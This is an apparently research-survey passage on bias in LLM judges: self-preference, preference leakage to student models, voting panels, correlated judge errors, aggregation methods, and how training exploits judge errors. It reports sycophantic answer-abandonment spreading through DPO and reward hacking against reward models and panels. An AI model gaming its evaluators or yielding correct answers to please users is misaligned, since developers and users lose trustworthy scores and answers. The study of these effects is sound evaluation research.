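Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing from the experiment altogether. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 of 200 ready-made story ingredients, such as an event or a character, and did so 30 times. The models then graded one another's selections on a seven-point scale without knowing whose they were. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above the rest, but so highly did nearly every other judge rate them that quality seems the likelier explanation. After adjustment for quality and for how strict each judge was, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. (This leaves out two judges that gave almost everything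 the same scores.)

The selections were still distinctive enough that a simple classifier could identify which model had made a given selection about half the time, compared with a tenth of the time by guessing. So the judges could have favored familiar choices, but on average they did not. This would be expected if self-preference depends on wording, but Chae and colleagues didn't have the same models judge written stories for comparison.

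An average bias near zero also doesn't show that any one judge is unbiased. Chae and colleagues found that individual judges varied widely around the average, and Yang and colleagues found strong biases in both directions. A developer who relies on one judge therefore has to measure that judge's bias on the task at hand, preferably by comparing its scores with other judges' scores for the same answers.

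The errors that Roytburg and colleagues subtract still affect training. A judge that rewards a wrong answer because it fails to detect the mistake pushes the model in the same direction as a judge that favors its own work. Zhou's small Qwen model, for instance, could have come to accept nearly all of its own math answers simply because it couldn't distinguish the right ones from the wrong ones. The cause still matters when choosing a remedy, because switching to a judge from another family can help if the first judge overrates its relatives in particular, but not if it overrates everyone's mistakes and the new judge has the same weakness.

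## How much favoritism does a judge from another model family remove?

If a judge overrates its own family, the obvious remedy is a judge from another family. Awuni and colleagues measured an average family preference of 6.7 points. On medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that judges ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 places closer to first than outside judges did, although that figure also includes each judge's opinion of its own answer. The amount of favoritism a new judge removes depends on how closely it is related to the model it grades. Models can be related through their training data as well as through their developer.

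### Judges and their students

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge favors a "student" model trained on the judge's own writing. GPT-4o (OpenAI), Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) and Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned three copies of Mistral 7B, one on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They used the raw pretrained versions, which had not yet learned a chatbot's style from any other source. The three students of each base model therefore differed only in whose answers they had imitated. All three large models then judged the students against one another on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 prompts).

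Write *W*(*i*, *j*) for the win rate that judge *j* gives to the student of model *i*, and *A*(*i*) for the average of the win rates that this student gets from the two judges being compared. The preference leakage score is

½ × [(*W*(*i*, *i*) − *A*(*i*)) / *A*(*i*) + (*W*(*j*, *j*) − *A*(*j*)) / *A*(*j*)].

For example, on AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave the same student 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the average of the two, 45.95%. Gemini gave its own student 63.2% and GPT-4o gave that student 44.9%, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above their average, 54.05%. The score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, or 18.4%.

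When every comparison has a winner, the score is close to the plain gap between the two judges, which is 18.3 percentage points here. Like the column score in the previous section, it compares judges on the same answers, so any difference in quality reflected in both judges' verdicts cancels out. But the gap alone doesn't show how much each judge contributed to it. If a developer replaced GPT-4o with Gemini, GPT-4o's student would lose 18.3 points, and some of that loss would come from Gemini favoring its own student. A check against human verdicts on 100 questions suggested that Gemini was the most biased of the three judges and Llama the least.

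Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judges were related to the models that wrote the training data. These scores are for the Mistral students, averaged over the two benchmarks:

| How the judge is related to the writer of the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had learned from the judge's answers; same prompts | 19.3% |
| Writer had learned from the judge's answers; new prompts | 22.3% |
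| Same family and series (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges) | 2.8% |

Even switching to a closely related judge removed about 62% of the measured favoritism, and switching to an older, more distantly related one removed about 88%. The 88% may be an overestimate because the older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are weaker models, and two judges that picked at random would score zero on this measure. Small differences in the table also mean little, because rewording the judges' instructions moved the same-model score on Arena-Hard from 28.7% to 38.7%.

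The inherited cases matter most for choosing a judge. In these cases, a Mistral model that had learned from GPT-4o or Gemini wrote the training data for a fresh Mistral model. Even after this second round of copying, the judges favored the style almost as strongly as before. The developer's name is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether a judge is unrelated to the model it evaluates. Two models from different companies may both have learned from the same chatbot's answers, and companies often don't disclose this.

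Some pairs of judges showed almost no leakage. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 scored −0.1% with the Mistral students and 1.7% with the Qwen students. Llama 3.3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −3.5% and 0.9%. Every pair that included Gemini scored between 11.8% and 27.9%. A score near zero could mean that neither judge favors its own student, or that the two judges share a preference that cancels out in the score. Either way, a developer who replaced one judge with the other would see little change in the verdicts.

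### Writing passes on more than grading

In all of these tests, the students had imitated the related model's answers. An outside judge in a self-training loop only grades answers, so Li and colleagues' comparison of training methods is closer to that setting. They fine-tuned Mistral on human-written answers, had GPT-4o or Gemini pick the better of two answers to each prompt, and trained Mistral on those choices with direct preference optimization (DPO). The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the large models' answers. It was −2.7% when the student saw four of those answers as examples in its prompt instead of being trained on them.

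Imitation therefore seems to transfer style much more strongly than grading does. This makes sense because an imitated answer gives the student every choice of word and layout, while a verdict gives it only which of two existing answers won. However, the 5.2% came from a single round. A loop collects new verdicts in every round, so small effects in the same direction could add up.

DPO can pass on more of an unwanted trait than SFT does, so it is not inherently safer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied preference pairs in which other models had written the answers, and measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. SFT on the same chosen answers produced less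 than half of that increase.

The two results are consistent if the main question is who wrote the answers. In half of Olmo's pairs, the chosen answer always came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. The larger model gives in to users 22.5 times as often, and Olmo picked up that difference through DPO even though the pairs contained no open examples of giving in. Training on these pairs alone brought the rate of giving in to 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels brought it down to 0.6%. In the other half, GPT-4.1 had selected the chosen and rejected answers from those of 23 models. Training on those pairs alone produced less than half the effect of the full dataset. Blank and colleagues suggest that a varied pool of writers is less likely to push one model's trait to an extreme. A stylistic habit could spread through the same kind of contrast, although giving in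 to users is not itself a matter of style.

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports a related problem that arises when one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones. Style alone can sometimes distinguish the two groups almost perfectly, so training can teach the difference in style instead of the difference in quality. Drawing the answers from more families improved results for most of the models tested, even without a judge.

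### An outside judge has tastes too

An outside judge may also pull a model toward the judge's own preferences. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) studied which brands language models recommend, including Tulu 3 8B. Tulu's developers had GPT-4o rate answers from a pool of 22 models to make preference pairs. Where GPT-4o and Tulu's base model favored different brands, DPO moved Tulu's choice toward GPT-4o's brand by 8 points, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14. The preference data contained almost no brand recommendations, so Tulu is very unlikely to have learned the brands from examples. Parikh suspects it picked up a broader taste from GPT-4o.

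The evidence for the judge's role is indirect. Parikh did not compare Tulu with a version trained on another judge's ratings, and the GPT-4o available for the test was a later release than the one that had rated the data. Still, the result gives reason to expect that changing the judge would remove the special advantage of the model's own habits and reinforce any habits the new judge rates highly. An outside judge has the advantage of not changing as the model changes, so the model at least drifts in a fixed direction.

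A judge that agrees well with people on average can still reward something the developer doesn't want, so a developer needs to know a judge's biases as well as its accuracy, as *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) recommends. Of the four judges compared in that paper, three were biased by the length of an answer and Skywork was not.

### The first jury

A panel avoids depending on any one judge's taste. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) popularized the idea with a panel of three small models from different developers: Command R from Cohere, Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI. On factual questions, each judge checked whether an answer matched a reference answer, and the majority decided the outcome. On Arena-Hard's open-ended prompts, the judges compared answers on a five-point scale, and the researchers averaged the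 scores because three judges often produced no clear majority.

On three sets of factual questions, the panel agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-4 did. Its agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867, compared with GPT-4's 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830. The lead depended partly on GPT-4's instructions, since telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa on the first set to 0.725. The best single member on each set scored 0.749, 0.902 and 0.873, so the panel was barely better on the first two sets and slightly worse on the third. The panel's benefit was that it was close to the top on every set, while the best member changed from one set to another.

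The panel's clearest gain was on Arena-Hard, where its ranking of models had a correlation of 0.917 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.817 for GPT-4 and 0.883 for the best individual panel members. GPT-4 also ranked another version of itself second, while people ranked it fourth.

Verga and colleagues checked for favoritism by comparing the accuracy each judge reported for a model with the accuracy human graders reported. On one set of questions, every model that also served as a judge gave itself a higher score than any other judge gave it. On another, the three-judge panel's errors varied least from model to model, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, while GPT-3.5's varied most, at 6.1. At the prices of the time, running the panel cost between a seventh and an eighth as much as running GPT-4.

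These experiments only evaluated finished answers, and most of the questions had a reference answer that left judges little room to favor a style. Also, when the panel graded a GPT model, GPT-3.5 still had one of the three votes, so the panel reduced the favoritism without removing it.

### How voting changes a lean

Simple arithmetic shows how much dilution to expect. As in the toy calculation in the first section, suppose that two answers are equally good and only one has a certain verbal habit. Judge *i* picks the answer with the habit with probability 1/2 + *b*ᵢ, and three judges vote independently. The majority picks it with probability

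1/2 + (*b*₁ + *b*₂ + *b*₃)/2 − 2*b*₁*b*₂*b*₃.

The last term is tiny when the biases are small, so the panel's bias is roughly half the sum of its members' biases. The table also shows what happens to a habit that starts in 10% of answers if each new model copies the winners exactly.

| Each judge's chance of picking the habit | Panel's chance | Round in which the habit passes 50% |
|---|---|---|
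| 60%, 50%, 50% | 55% | 23rd |
| 60%, 60%, 50% | 60% | 12th |
| 60%, 60%, 60% | 64.8% | 8th |
| 60%, 50%, 40% | 50% | never |

If the only biased judge comes from the model's own family, adding two neutral judges halves the bias, and the habit takes almost twice as long to spread. But if one of the two added judges shares the lean, the panel is no better than the first judge alone. If all three share it, the panel is worse than any of its members. This is because voting averages out the randomness that partly hides a single judge's lean, but leaves the shared lean in place. When nine independent judges each pick the habit 60% of the time, the majority picks it 73% of the time.

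Averaging scores instead of counting votes does not avoid this. If the random variation in each judge's scores is normally distributed and equally large, the panel picks the response with the habit about 56% of the time when one judge favors it 60% of the time, and about 67% of the time when all three do.

Replacing a biased judge with a panel of that judge and two others is therefore an improvement only if the other two judges' biases add up to less than its own. It is also better to leave judges from the model's own family off the panel, because a panel of one biased and two neutral judges still leans toward the habit, while either neutral judge alone would not. Panels are useful because nobody knows in advance which judge is neutral about which habit. A developer who knew could use the neutral judge for each habit and wouldn't need a vote. The calculation assumes that judges make their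 mistakes independently.

### Composition and size

Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *CoEval*, give an example of biases that do cancel. In their system, a pool of models write test questions, answer them and grade one another. They measured the correlation between each judge's scores and the length of the answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to give longer answers lower scores (−0.177), while the small open model SmolLM2 tended to give them higher scores (+0.234). The average of the panel's four judges had a correlation of only +0.010, with a 95% interval that included zero.

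This worked because the judges' biases had opposite signs. The stronger OpenAI judges were biased against length, and the small open ones were biased toward it. Apartsin and Aperstein caution that the signs followed the models' strength as well as their developers. The result therefore doesn't show that different families generally have opposite biases. A panel of strong models from three developers might all favor headings and tidy lists.

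More judges didn't mean a more reliable panel either. Two well-matched judges had a reliability of 0.70, on a scale where 1 means that the panel's average score contains no disagreement between judges. Adding a third lowered this to 0.45, and adding a fourth lowered it to 0.40. The Spearman–Brown formula explains the fall. If the average correlation between two judges is *r*, the reliability of *k* judges is

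*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

More judges always help if *r* stays fixed, but the reported figures imply that it fell from about 0.54 with two judges to 0.21 with three and 0.14 with four. The new judges agreed so poorly with the others that adding them did more harm than averaging could offset.

Apartsin and Aperstein conclude that "composition", meaning a mix of vendors, matters more than size. The reliability figures only partly support this. They show that weak or erratic judges can spoil a panel, but they include no comparison between a mixed panel and an equally capable panel from one vendor. Reliability also measures agreement rather than fairness. Judges that favor the same phrases will agree closely, so a developer who selects a panel for agreement may select for the shared bias that makes voting dangerous.

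The same difficulty arises with weighted voting. *CoEval* can weight each judge by how well it agrees with the others, without needing correct answers. This worked when the faulty judges were broken in different ways. Adding three such judges to a panel of four cut the plain average's correlation with reference scores from 0.238 to 0.126, and weighting brought the correlation back to 0.228. But when five judges shared the same error and only four were competent, the five became the consensus and the weighting inverted the ranking.

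On the tasks used to compare single judges, the panel's correlation with the reference scores was 0.238, while the individual judges' correlations ranged from −0.04 to 0.31. The panel was a safe choice, though the best single judge did better. Picking that judge in advance would have required labels that a developer often doesn't have.

*CoEval* can also drop any judge from the same vendor as the model it is grading. In the paper's tests, this left every ranking unchanged and moved no model's score by more than 0.016 on a 0-to-1 scale. A separate estimate of how much GPT-4o mini favored itself was +0.04 on clinical questions and −0.04 on both legal and drug-interaction questions, so there was apparently little favoritism to remove. Still, the exclusion has almost no downside, and it is especially easy to apply in a self-training loop because every answer comes from the same family.

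### Training one judge on two models' opinions

Running a panel on every answer multiplies the number of verdicts a developer must pay for. A developer can instead train a single judge on opinions from more than one model. Small judges often learn from GPT-4's verdicts and written explanations. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that these judges also learn to favor GPT-4's answers.

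The main test used pairs in which GPT-4 had deliberately written a flawed answer and another model had written a better one. Guessing would be right half the time. Mistral 7B picked the better answer 32.2% of the time before it was trained as a judge, and only 18.2% after learning from GPT-4. Some of this must be a general weakness for polished but wrong answers, since the flawed answers were designed to mislead judges. But a copy that learned from GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 26.9%, so part of the drop came from learning from GPT-4 in particular.

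Liu and colleagues' remedy adds an "assistant" model in three steps:

1. They train a small model with DPO on pairs where GPT-4 and the assistant agree about the winner, and use it to discard training examples without a clear difference in quality.
2. The assistant lists serious flaws in both answers and rewrites GPT-4's explanation to take them into account.
3. Mistral learns to judge from the examples that remain.

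With Qwen2.5 7B as the assistant, the trained judge scored 37.3%. Simpler methods achieved most of that improvement. Training on a mix of Qwen's and GPT-4's verdicts and explanations gave 33.5%, and training on Qwen's alone gave 36.0%. The full method was more accurate than training on Qwen's alone on some ordinary tests, such as agreement with human votes in the Chatbot Arena (60.8% against 56.5%).

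The assistant may not have to come from another family. Mixing in GPT-3.5's opinions raised the score only slightly, to 19.4%, which fits the idea that another developer's model brings more independent opinions. But the full method reached 39.1% with GPT-3.5 as the assistant, slightly better than with Qwen. Having a second model look specifically for serious flaws may matter as much as where that model comes from. Even the best of these judges did worse than guessing on this test, and the study didn't use them to train a model that writes.

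### Who grades whom in practice

According to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), GPT-4.1 judged about half of the preference pairs used to train the ordinary chat version of this open model. The other half needed no judge, because the developers always preferred Qwen3 32B's answer to that of a much smaller Qwen model. Later, during reinforcement learning, Qwen3 32B also scored Olmo 3's answers to open-ended chat prompts.

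Olmo therefore didn't grade itself, but its outside judge, Qwen3 32B, had written many of the answers that Olmo learned to prefer. In Li and colleagues' experiments, favoritism was strongest when the same model wrote the training answers and judged the student. Their figure applies to SFT, so the effect on Olmo could be smaller or larger.

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese models, describes a simpler replacement. The fine-tuned model writes four answers to each prompt, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, scores most of them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. Answers with very different scores form the preference pairs. This is close to one round of Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop, except that another model does the scoring. DeepSeek-V4, by contrast, grades its own answers on tasks that a program can't easily check.

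Olmo 3 uses judges from two families, but at different stages of training, so their verdicts don't offset each other as votes on the same answer would. Tulu 3 and LLM-jp-4 each rely on one outside model to score their preference data. In all three, the model being trained doesn't do the grading, but it is still exposed to one other model's preferences at a time.

It is still unknown whether a panel would better limit the growth of a model's style. A literature search found no experiment that trained the same model once on its own verdicts and once on a mixed panel's, then compared the writing. Such an experiment would need to start both runs from the same model and prompts, and count favorite phrases, length and formatting after every round. A third run with a single outside judge would show whether any improvement came from the voting or from taking the grading away from the model.

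## How many independent opinions does a mixed panel hold?

The voting calculation in the previous section assumed that judges make mistakes independently, but real judges don't. A panel corrects a judge's mistake only when enough of the other judges avoid it. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If they all fail on the same items, the majority is right 70% of the time, and the second and third judges add nothing. Averaging cannot remove a *shared error*, which is a mistake that every judge makes on the same answer.

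### Counting effective votes

The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the actual panel. To calculate it, score each verdict 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose that every judge's errors have the same variance σ² and that the errors of any two judges have correlation *r*. The average error of *k* judges then has variance

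σ² × (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*,

while the average error of *n* independent judges has variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

When the correlations differ from pair to pair, *r* is their mean. Nine judges with *r* = 0.391 have 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18 effective votes. As the panel grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/*r*, which is 2.56 here, so even a hundred such judges would be worth fewer than three independent ones.

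The denominator is the same as in the Spearman–Brown formula for a panel's reliability, but there *r* was the correlation between judges' scores, which can be high because the judges all recognize good answers. Here *r* is the correlation between their errors, so a higher value means the panel holds fewer independent opinions.

### Nine judges, about two votes

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The panel had nine judges from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Kohli tested them on 1,000 items from each of four datasets. MNLI and SNLI ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. AlphaNLI asks which of two events better explains a pair of observations. Each item in these three datasets had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the majority label as correct. The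 fourth dataset, RewardBench, asks which of two answers to a prompt is better and has its own answer key.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best judge's accuracy | Predicted accuracy of independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

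On the three datasets with human labels, the panel fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of what independent votes would achieve. The best single judge practically matched the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other two.

Some overlap in the judges' errors is unavoidable, because every judge is more likely to get hard items wrong. To account for this, Kohli sorted items into three levels by how much people disagreed about them and simulated independent votes within each level. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI. With ten levels it explained 13.5%, and no more than about a third on any dataset. Even on the MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges amounted to only 2.67 effective votes.

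The judges agreed unanimously on 319 of the MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. A developer who trains only on preference pairs on which all the judges agree will therefore still train on some shared errors. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference to the effective number of independent opinions, and having the judges reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

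These results agree with the 2024 jury experiments of Verga and colleagues, in which a panel did well but was hardly better than its own best member on factual questions. Kohli explains the apparent conflict by saying that the jury paper compared panels with the average judge, which a panel can beat while losing to its best member. Kohli's own panel did so on MNLI, where it scored 4.5 points above its members' average of 67.5%. But Verga and colleagues mainly compared their panel with GPT-4. In both studies, the best judge changed from one dataset to another. In Kohli's, Qwen3-32B led on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI.

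People seem to make more varied mistakes than models. Kohli estimated that ten human labels per item amount to 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models. But the comparison favors people in two ways. Kohli drew the labels at random from the 100 on each item instead of following the same ten people across items, which erases any habits that particular people share. The human majority also defines the correct answer, so a bias that most people share never counts as an error.

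### Do different families make different mistakes?

Using judges from different families only modestly reduces the correlation between their errors. On MNLI, the correlation was 0.437 for Kohli's two OpenAI judges and 0.435 for the two Meta judges, compared with an average of 0.389 for judges from different families. The three pairs with the most correlated errors all combined judges from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation (0.603). The gap between same-family and cross-family pairs was wider on RewardBench, at 0.109, so family may matter more when judges compare whole answers.

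Keeping only the most accurate judge from each family left seven judges with 1.93 effective votes. This implies an average error correlation of about 0.44, higher than in the full panel. Kohli attributes the higher correlation to selection, since the best judges get the easier items right and fail together on the hard ones.

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) found a larger difference between families. Its judges decided whether the text of a product listing supported a claim about the product, such as its color or material. Seven models from seven developers each judged 12,726 products under three prompts, making 21 judge configurations. Error correlations averaged 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Because each family had only one model, the 0.53 is the correlation between the same model's errors under different prompts. The overall average of 0.36 gives about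 2.6 effective votes from 21 configurations. By the same formula, the seven models with one prompt each would give about 2.3 effective votes, so the other 14 configurations added roughly a quarter of a vote.

This panel did beat its best member, with 95.2% accuracy against 92.1%, but part of that lead comes from how the reference labels were made. Scarinci and colleagues generated each product text to fit a chosen label and accepted the label without review whenever the panel's majority agreed with it, which happened in 88.9% of cases. The panel was therefore scored as correct on all of these cases. Most of the accepted labels were right, since an expert who checked 400 of them overturned only 3%. The labeling method has less effect on the comparison between small panels, where three families with one prompt each averaged 91.8% and one family with three prompts reached 89.9%.

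Adding many more families and newer models doesn't seem to raise the number of effective votes much. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models from ten developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, on Kohli's three human-labeled datasets. By the formula above, all 32 together held 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes on the three datasets.

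That count treats the majority label as the only right answer, even when 60 people chose one label and 40 chose another. Li and colleagues therefore also measured how closely the judges' split matched the human split, and compared the judges' error with that of a random sample of people, which shrinks as the sample grows. The 32 judges' error matched that of a sample of 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Extending the trend to an unlimited number of similar judges raises these figures to only 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

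Another measure leaves out how far the judges stray from human opinion and counts only how varied their deviations are. It gives 4.2, 6.5 and 6.5 people. Both sets of figures are correct for what they measure, but a panel whose judges err in many different ways can still be wrong, so the smaller figures are the better guide to how well it stands in for people.

The same study suggests that choosing judges whose deviations overlap less works better than counting developers. Limiting nine-judge panels to one judge per developer left the variety measure unchanged on MNLI and raised it by about 0.1 on the other two datasets. Li and colleagues then took the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them with judges whose deviations overlapped less with the rest. Variety rose by between 25% and 56%. The panel's accuracy also rose slightly, by 0.1 to 1.1 points, even though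 the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy and the judges they replaced ranked between first and sixth. These gains may shrink on new data, because the researchers chose and tested the panels on the same items.

Nobody has fully explained why models from competing companies make the same mistakes. Kohli cites work by Kim and colleagues (2025) on more than 350 models, which agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. Overlapping training data and similar training methods are likely causes. Models may also have learned from the same chatbot's answers, as the previous section described. Some of the overlap looks like a shared bias rather than a shared lack of knowledge. On the MNLI items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, about half of the mistakes were contradiction labels where people saw no contradiction.

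### What better ways of combining verdicts can repair

Several methods can combine the same verdicts more effectively, but which one helps depends on what is wrong with the judges.

Kohli found little to gain from weighted voting, which helps when some judges are less reliable than others. Weighting each judge by its known accuracy raised the panel's score on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone, lowered the MNLI score to 70.7% but raised the AlphaNLI score by 0.8 points. Weights based on how judges' errors overlap closed about a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

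*Who can we trust?*, by Qian, Sun and colleagues, reports better results for comparisons between pieces of text. Its method, BT-σ, estimates the quality of each text and the reliability of each judge at the same time, without human labels, and consistently beat simple averaging. The reliability estimates closely track how consistent a judge is, meaning how rarely it prefers A to B, B to C and then C to A. This helps identify erratic judges, but a judge that always prefers the answer with more headings is perfectly consistent, so this weighting could give a strong stylistic bias more influence.

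*Robust averaging* reduces the effect of occasional wild scores. Suppose two judges give an answer 3.0 and 3.2, but the scoring program can't read a third judge's output and records it as 0. The mean is 2.07, but the median is 3.0. When judges score several qualities at once, *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. In a test that replaced 30% of the scores with random combinations of the lowest and highest ratings, a three-judge panel's error was about 19% smaller with the geometric median than with the mean. With no added corruption, the error was at most 6.4% larger with the geometric median.

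The need for this protection varies. Unreadable output affected 0.6% of real scores on one dataset, but 33% of those from the smallest judge on a set of multilingual prompts. The method fails when most of the judges are faulty. If an answer deserves a 3 and one judge gives it a 3, but the other two give it a 4 because they like its formatting, the mean is 3.67 and the median is 4, the same as if all three judges had given it a 4.

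*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a third approach, which tries to reduce each judge's preference for text like its own. Ten models answered the same prompts and judged one another's answers. A small neural network then adjusted each verdict according to how closely the competing answers resembled the judge's own. The researchers trained the network to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all ten. Before the correction, judges' ratings of themselves ranged from 21% below to 56% above the ratings other judges gave them. Afterward, the range was 15% below to 4% above. The judges' average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

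Averaging the ten uncorrected judges did better still, with a correlation of 0.89. The correction is therefore most useful to a developer who can run only one judge in everyday use. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that was not given the judge's own answer. This version made the judges agree with one another even more, but lowered their correlation with people to 0.51. The researchers acknowledge that if most judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, their method may reinforce it.

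Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to remove shared biases of exactly this kind. In its simplest form, their model treats judge *j*'s score as

*a*ⱼ × quality + *c*ⱼ × length + noise,

where *a*ⱼ and *c*ⱼ are the judge's sensitivities to quality and length. Length stands here for any outside influence that several judges respond to. By examining how the judges' scores rise and fall together, the method tries to recover the influences behind them and keep only quality. It reduced error by up to 26.8% in tests on 12 public benchmarks.

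This can work only if the ratio of *c*ⱼ to *a*ⱼ varies between judges. If it is the same for every judge, they all report the same blend of quality and length, and no calculation can separate the two. The proof for continuous scores makes the stronger assumption that the two lists of sensitivities are orthogonal. This cannot hold exactly if every judge rewards both quality and length, though the method tolerates small departures. By default, the method treats the strongest influence it recovers as quality. If the judges' scores depend more on polish than on substance, it will treat polish as quality and discard substance. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify quality when this is a risk.

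### From correctness to style

Most of this evidence concerns questions with a right answer. The closest evidence on open-ended answers comes from Acharya and colleagues, whose judges rated qualities such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. The researchers measured how often judges came close to the reference ratings on the same answers, and estimated that three judges provide about 1.5 effective votes. Three judges with Kohli's MNLI correlation would provide 1.7, so judges seem no more independent on open-ended answers. However, the reference ratings on one of the two datasets came from GPT-4 rather than people.

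The effective number also misses bias that all the judges share, which matters most for a model's style. The nine judges in the previous section's example all favored the same verbal habit but chose independently, so by the formula they count as nine independent votes, even though voting made the bias stronger. The formula measures only how much random variation averaging will remove, so it doesn't capture a bias that every judge has to the same degree. A more independent panel can therefore amplify a shared bias more than a less independent one.

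Judges can also share mistakes about logic without sharing preferences in writing style. The judges in *CoEval*, for instance, had opposite biases about length, so their panel was nearly neutral on it. A developer worried about style therefore has to measure style preferences directly. The developer can, for example, write pairs of answers that differ only in one feature, such as headings or a favorite phrase, and count how often each judge picks the version with that feature. The developer can then choose judges whose biases cancel, or drop the most biased ones. This takes no elaborate statistics, but it works only for preferences that someone has thought to test.

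## Does a panel still work once a model is trained to please it?

A panel can be fairly accurate on finished answers and still be a poor guide for training. In an evaluation, the panel misjudges some of the answers the model happened to write. Training generates many answers and reinforces the ones with the highest scores. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the panel overrates it, so training also pushes the model toward whatever the panel overrates.

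This happens even if the panel's mistakes average out to zero. Suppose that answer quality and a judge's errors are independent, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. The judge's error averages zero on a random answer but 1.46 points on the highest-scoring of 32. That answer is also 1.46 points better than average, so picking it helps, but its score shows twice the real improvement.

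Researchers first studied the problem in reward models, as Afrin and Shihab recount in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026). In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimized answers against a small reward model and used a larger one as a stand-in for human judgment. As optimization continued, the larger model's scores rose and then fell. Coste and colleagues (2024) found that combining several reward models could greatly reduce this decline, particularly with cautious rules such as using the lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that combinations worked better when the members were pretrained separately than when they were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Even separately pretrained members shared some weaknesses, which optimization still exploited.

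### Private and shared error

Afrin and Shihab's theory explains this pattern. Split judge *j*'s error on an answer into two parts, *c* + *u*ⱼ. The shared part *c* is the same for every judge, while the private part *u*ⱼ belongs to that judge alone and is independent of the others. When *J* judges average their scores, the variance of the panel's error is

*v* = Var(*c*) + Var(*u*)/*J*.

If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, then the shared part of the error, *c*, has variance ρσ² and the private part, *u*, has variance (1 − ρ)σ². These are the terms in the formula behind the effective number of votes. With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.4, averaging nine judges instead of using one cuts the private variance from 0.6 to 0.07 but leaves the shared variance at 0.4.

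A panel's scoring errors can distort training only if they differ from answer to answer. Adding a point to every answer's score doesn't change which answer wins, but adding a point only to answers with headings can.

### How much can a search exploit?

*Best-of-K selection* means generating *K* answers and keeping the one with the highest score. It is a simple stand-in for training pressure, and Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on the harm it can do. If large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution with variance *v*, the panel overstates the winner's quality on average by at most

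√(2*v* log *K*),

where log is the natural logarithm. (This leaves out any constant that the panel adds to every answer.)

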